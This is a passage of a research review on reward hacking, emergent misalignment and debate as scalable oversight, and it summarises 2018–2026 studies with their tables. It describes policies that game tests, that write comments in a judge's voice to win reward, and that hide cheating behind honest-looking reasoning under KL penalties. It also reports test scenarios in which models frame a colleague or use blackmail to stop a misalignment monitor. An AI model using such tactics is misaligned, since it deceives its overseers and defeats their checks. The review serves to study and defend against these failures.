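*Inoculation prompting* was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tried. During training, the prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it mostly does not develop the broader misbehavior. This suggests that the harm comes less from cheating itself than from the model learning to do something it classifies as wrong.

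*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately incorrect, so that an honest solution would fail. Its misalignment score, from 0 to 1, is the average of ten measures graded by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Policies that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36, clearly above policies that did not. With inoculation prompts, policies cheated but scored about the same as policies that never cheated.

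These runs lasted only 24 steps. The prompt described the tricks, so the model did not have to find them by chance. A short run therefore gives little protection once a policy has learned an exploit, and the broader misbehavior can appear just as quickly.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. Afterwards the model spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged, so a developer who had only asked for its opinion would have expected less misalignment. But when the model learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

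*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute (March 2026), reports less consistent results. They trained open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, using three tricks like Anthropic's. In one test, the model could frame a colleague for a legal violation so that its own trading program would expand. In another, it could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system for detecting misaligned AI. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses in selected runs without a KL penalty. The runs with prompts are among the worst the researchers found.

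| Model | Learned of the tricks from | Framing a colleague | Stopping the monitor | Questions about its values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 18 | 1 | 3 |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Prompt | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | Documents | 65 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | Documents | 39 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | Documents | 25 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | Documents | 15 | 15 | 1.5 |

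The high rates are mostly confined to one test, and two runs of the same model differ by up to 26 points. Some of the misbehavior came from sources other than cheating, since the 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly toward misalignment even when it trained on tasks where the tricks did not work. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, though each prompt had only one run.

Cheating did not lead to broad misalignment when other researchers trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on a wider range of coding tasks, with no KL penalty and without describing the tricks in advance. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated on some new tasks, but they showed almost no misalignment on Anthropic's tests, except on one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. This held even when the prompts condemned cheating in the strongest terms, which might have taught the models to see themselves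 as disobedient. The models were not immune to broad misalignment, since both developed it when the researchers trained them to imitate examples of insecure code.

One possible explanation is that varied tasks teach a model separate tricks, while a few tricks that always work teach it to see itself as a cheater. The synthetic documents may also matter, because they present reward hacking as a single kind of behavior that a model can associate with bad characters. These are guesses, since the studies differ in models, tasks and training methods all at once.

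Reward hacking can spread to new tasks without leading to wider misbehavior. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that reinforcement learning amplified reward hacking and spread it beyond the type of task where the model had learned it. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), fine-tuning on many low-stakes hacks also leads to hacking in new settings, and in some cases to unrelated harmful behavior.

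This evidence shows that exploitation is not always harmless, but it applies only indirectly to AI judges. In the reinforcement learning experiments above, the policies cheated on programs that checked code, where the cheating was obvious. A policy that learns to write longer answers because a judge scores them higher may not represent this as cheating. The model trained by Liu and colleagues invented a content policy to justify a refusal, which seems more likely to lead to broader dishonesty.

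KL penalties may also make exploitation harder to notice. When Golechha and colleagues compared policies trained without a KL penalty (β = 0) and with one (β = 0.02), both cheated at similar rates, but the penalized policies more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt and then cheated anyway. A plausible reason is that the penalty applies to every word of the reasoning, so a long discussion of cheating incurs a larger penalty than the short trick itself. The penalized policies also showed less misalignment on the tests, but the researchers caution that hidden reasoning could make misalignment harder to detect. The comparison covered only a few runs. If the effect is general, adding a KL penalty could make spot checks of a model's reasoning less effective.

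## Overseers designed to withstand strong optimization

KL penalties, early stopping and spot checks limit how far a policy can search for the judge's errors. Most scalable oversight proposals don't limit this search, but try to arrange training so that exploiting an error loses reward. The overseer must then be robust even when judging work it could not have evaluated alone. Debate is the best-studied proposal, and several experiments in 2026 used it to train models or simulated such training.

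### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for two models and a judge. Both models see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number. The judge reads the exchange and picks the model that gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, and each model is trained to win more often. After training, developers need only the opening answer, so the rest of the debate exists to produce an accurate reward.

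In the paper's example, two players debate where someone should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. Each reply attacks a weak point in the last one, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both players are strong and one runs out of good replies, that is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice can tell who won a game of Go without being able to judge the moves.

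The mathematical version replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that answers yes or no. Compare the questions that $H$ can settle with one model and with two:

$$\exists x\; H(q,x) \qquad\qquad \exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

A single model wins if any argument $x$ about question $q$ convinces the judge, but in a debate the argument must also survive every possible reply $y$. Each further turn adds another layer of argument or reply. Irving and colleagues showed that, with enough turns and perfect play, debate can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

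For example, suppose a player states how many primes there are below $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent picks that half, and the player has to split it again. After 40 rounds the dispute concerns a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. A player who states a false total therefore loses, even though the judge never counts the primes.

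Amplification, a related proposal, has a person break a hard question into easier ones for the model to answer. Both methods replace a judgment that is too hard for the overseer with a series of smaller ones it can make.

### What the argument assumes

The theorem assumes perfect players and a judge that never misapplies its own test. For real models and judges, Irving and colleagues rely on the empirical claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie." The judge has to be good enough to recognize a refutation, even of something it already believes. The players also have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same weights for both players helps keep their strength similar.

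Training must also come close to the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, and stay there. Irving and colleagues describe how both players might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, so that lying becomes a winning strategy again. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the claim holds beyond easily checked facts and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

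Debate therefore needs strong optimization, at least of the player who looks for flaws. A KL penalty that kept this player close to the reference model could leave it too weak to expose the other player's lies.

In the first experiment in the 2018 paper, two players saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge, a small frozen classifier. With six random pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of digits. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the true digit won 88.9% of the time, and the liar won the remaining games. The players searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, so this was fairly strong optimization against a fixed judge.

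Most successful lies claimed the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let players reveal only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the empty space that would rule out an 8. This fits Gleave's argument that oversight schemes inherit the weaknesses of their judges.

### How a critic changes the reward

The difference between debate and a KL penalty is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose a judge working alone accepts some exploit 90% of the time and an ordinary attempt 40% of the time. If the acceptance rate is the reward, the exploit earns 0.5 more, the same gap as in the earlier worked example. Now add a critic that talks the judge out of accepting the exploit with probability $f$, and out of accepting an ordinary attempt with probability $s$. The exploit stops paying when

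$$0.9\,(1-f) < 0.4\,(1-s)$$

The table shows how the best policy under a KL penalty changes the exploit's odds relative to an ordinary attempt.

| Critic | Exploit's reward | Ordinary reward | Change in odds, β = 0.1 | Change in odds, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.40 | 148 times higher | 72 billion times higher |
| Discerning (f = 0.7, s = 0.1) | 0.27 | 0.36 | Down to 41% | Down to 1% |
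| Indiscriminate (f = s = 0.7) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 4.5 times higher | 1,800 times higher |
| Unbeatable (f = s = 1) | 0 | 0 | No change | No change |

With a discerning critic, weakening the KL penalty makes the exploit rarer, because further optimization selects against it. An indiscriminate critic shrinks the exploit's reward advantage without reversing it, so the developer still has to limit optimization. An unbeatable critic leaves no training signal, because every solution earns zero reward. Whether debate can replace weak optimization depends on which of these critics training produces.

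### Debate training at Google DeepMind

In August 2026, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, compared debate with ordinary RLAIF. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, frozen model. The task was competition mathematics, and neither the players nor the judge saw the true answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

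In the debate runs, the policy wrote a solution as the solver and a critique as the critic, and it could reason privately before each. The judge read both texts and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. Each role's reward was the share of eight sampled verdicts in its favor, so if six favored the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline runs, the judge saw only the solution. Another run rewarded the policy for matching the true answer, to show how much improvement was possible.

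| Source of reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Declined |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Held steady |
| True answers | 77.3% | Held steady |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain at the peak is only two points, and the researchers consider the stability more important because it means a developer doesn't need to pick the best checkpoint.

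### How the baseline exploited its judge

To track exploitation, Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the true answers, using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

$$\text{MCC}=(A_{\text{correct}}-A_{\text{wrong}})\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{A\,(1-A)}}$$

Here $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the share of wrong solutions it accepts, $A$ is the share of all solutions it accepts, and $p$ is the share of all solutions that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness scores 0.

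MCC shows when a judge is starting to accept everything. Suppose 700 of 1,000 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 630 of them and 150 of the 300 wrong ones. It is right 78% of the time and has an MCC of 0.44. If it later accepts 690 correct and 270 wrong solutions, it is still right 72% of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.20.

In the baseline runs, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

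In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding more. The task was to count the possible typing orders after lunch, given that letter 8 was done. The policy answered 128, having assumed that letter 9 would always come first, and the judge accepted the solution. The right answer is 704. The policy also wrote that "Bob can't find flaws", referring to the critic, although this run had no critic.

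Tricks that fool the judge seem to carry over to new problems better than mathematical skill does, perhaps because they work on every problem. With only a fifth of the training data, the policy trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but the gap between training and validation reward grew much less for the policy trained on the judge alone.

With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the impersonation did not take hold. The solver still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. To check for the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared, the researchers pitted solvers and critics from different stages of training against each other, and found no clear cycling. The solver stopped improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%.

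Debate also trained the solver more slowly, which complicates the comparison. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed in random seed, so none shows how a single player would have done at the slower pace. Slower training would delay the decline and may account for some of the stability. It less obviously explains the higher peak, and the researchers do not know what caused that.

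### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. They compared the solver alone, the solver with a critic, and the solver with a critic and a chance to write a rebuttal. The judge's MCC held up best with the rebuttal and worst with the solver alone, and accuracy followed the same order. Solver accuracy with the weakened judge and a rebuttal was nearly the same as with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge.

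The debates were less encouraging. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. In the longer game, the solver's rebuttal used bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to mathematical details than it did after a critique alone. But adding the rebuttal left only about a third of the training samples for the opening solution, so this comparison has the same problem with training speed as the main one.

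A separate test bears on the claim that lies are harder to sustain than to refute. The researchers trained only the critic, using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may thus be able to identify a wrong solution and still fail to persuade the judge, which is a serious limitation for a method that relies on persuasion.

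Rewards influenced the solver more than instructions did. The researchers told it to give convincing wrong answers, but after training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems because that was the easier way to win. This was a mild test, since a prompt is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

### The critic exploits the judge

Debate failed in preliminary runs without a length limit. The judge favored long texts, so critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem. In a post about the work, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team reports that the solver's accuracy collapsed. This outcome resembles that of the unbeatable critic in the table above. Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to end in judge exploitation unless developers restrict the players.

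The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and was penalized for going over, though its private reasoning could be any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy. Even with these limits, critiques used all capitals and demanded that the judge reject a "catastrophic" flaw, and at 150 words the critic sometimes dominated the game.

The critic's reward encourages this behavior. In the 2018 game, both players may argue for the truth, and neither is rewarded for fooling the judge. Google DeepMind's critic is rewarded whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Its default instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, and it often did so early in training but rarely by the end. The team accepts this because developers keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the ideal critic to a defense attorney who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty, and they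 admit that their own critic fell short of this.

Debate therefore still needed restraint in these runs, but the restraint came from the rules of the game instead of the policy's training. A KL penalty or an early stop limits how far the policy can change, whereas a word limit restricts what one player can write and lets both players train hard within that limit. Irving and colleagues had similarly recommended short statements because a single short sentence is unlikely to manipulate a person.

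With the new arrangement, nobody had to find the right moment to stop, and the solver held its accuracy long after the baseline had begun to decline. But a word limit addresses one known bias, the preference for length, and the weakened judge accepted short critiques with invented quotations. The limit can also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers could see that the limit worked because they had the true answers. Without those answers, a critic that wins nearly every time would still be easy to notice, but one that unfairly defeats a certain kind of good answer would not.

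Other researchers found that the critic exploited the judge more as training went on. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to play both solver and critic on math problems, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In a longer version of the game, it first agreed that the solution looked correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

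The solver's accuracy nevertheless rose, and with the small judge it ended higher than without a critic. This can happen because wrongly rejecting good answers harms training less than wrongly accepting bad ones. A judge that accepts 30% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones still gives correct ones a higher average reward, so the policy still improves, but more slowly. MCC can therefore fall without answers getting worse. Kenton and colleagues point out that this policy had nearly mastered its problems before training and that the researchers had restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens. The published curves also come from a single random seed.

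### When a critic improves the judge's verdicts

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested which judges benefit from a critic, without training any of the models. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued without a critic. The last column gives the change in macro-F1, a measure of the judge's accuracy that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally.

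| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on prompt |
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
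| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could easily be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also handled critiques badly. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. With a critic, it summarized the critic's opinion instead of testing it. The judges that benefited kept checking solutions themselves, and the rate at which they accepted bad solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

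Five pairs are too few to separate these two conditions from each other or from general ability. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics, concludes that debate helps only when the judge is above some capability threshold. Irving and colleagues had predicted such a threshold, and it is awkward for a method meant to let weak overseers supervise strong models.

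Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts. Google DeepMind's weakened judge benefited from a rebuttal, but its critic had been trained to win and had learned to bluff. An untrained critic may give the solver less to rebut.

### Whether the critic has to keep learning

The scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment simulated debate training with best-of-n sampling. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique, which came to more than 50,000 texts and cost about $500. The team chose the texts that did best with a weaker judge. On coding problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding one ordinary critique to each solution reversed this effect. Picking the most damaging critiques did not measurably improve accuracy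 further, which suggests that a fixed critic may be enough.

However, the optimization in this experiment was weak. Choosing the best of 20 solutions adds at most about 2 nats of KL divergence, by the best-of-n formula. The method also chooses separately for each question, so it cannot find a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge. The main analysis covered only 28 questions. Rebuttals helped on code and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

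A fixed critic did worse under actual reinforcement learning. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found frozen critics no better than having no critic. This is probably because the policy learns what a fixed critic overlooks, as it does with a fixed judge. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this directly in *RLAC*.

In their method, the critic doesn't try to persuade anyone. It names one specific thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An external validator then checks that one point, against Wikipedia for biographies or by running a test for code. If the flaw is real, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1. Training therefore aims at

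$$\max_{\text{policy}}\;\min_{\text{critic}}\;\mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)]$$

where $R$ is 1 if answer $a$ to prompt $s$ meets criterion $c$, and 0 if it does not. An answer meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail. A policy therefore cannot make up for a serious error with many easy points, as it can under a weighted checklist.

Wu and colleagues varied the critic and the validator while training Qwen3-4B to write eight-sentence biographies. The table gives average counts per biography.

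| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Trained critic, working validator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Frozen critic, working validator | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Validator giving random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The policy trained with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, but it achieved this by writing less, and it left out correct facts along with incorrect ones. It also learned quickly to avoid what the critic looked for, until the validator dismissed about 81% of the frozen critic's objections. The dismissal rate for the critic that kept learning rose more slowly, to about 60%. In the coding experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%.

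Wu and colleagues replaced the reference model with the current policy after every round, so these runs did not depend on keeping the policy close to its starting point. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9% as KL divergence grew. A policy trained on a fixed reward model also moved away from the starting model but reached only 72.3%.

This is good evidence that weak optimization is not the only way to keep a flawed reward from doing harm. But the robustness came largely from the validator, since training on random verdicts left the policy slightly worse than no training. *RLAC* reduces the number of trusted checks needed, using 76,800 where a method that verified every fact used 438,949. It does not help where no trusted check exists.

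### Fuzzy tasks and much weaker overseers

None of these studies trained a policy on a task whose answers nobody could check. Researchers can measure whether a method works on mathematics, code and biographical facts, but developers use AI judges mostly for essays, advice and research plans. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may be much worse at telling persuasion from sound reasoning on such tasks. They suggest training with small models on these tasks and using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of true answers. That judge can be fooled too, as when models trained by Liu and colleagues fooled the gold judge with invented content policies.

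The training experiments also provide little evidence about overseers far weaker than the policy. Google DeepMind's judge could solve 66.7% of the problems, and the policy trained with debate reached 74.7%. Both models belong to the same family and probably reason in similar ways. The widest gap in any of the comparisons, where the two Gemini models scored 12.5% and 62.5% on visual puzzles, comes from a test without training. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work on four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's success rate fell as the model it supervised became stronger.

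An older way to create a large gap is to hide information from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters to argue about a text that the judge could not read, and the judge's verdicts became more accurate. A judge who lacks the text can follow the argument once a debater quotes the right passage, but a quotation will not help an overseer that cannot follow the reasoning.

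A harder test would be to train a much stronger policy against a judge that often cannot verify a critique on its own. The researchers would have to fix the word limits and the length of training before looking at the true answers, because a developer working on essays or research plans would have no true answers to use for tuning.
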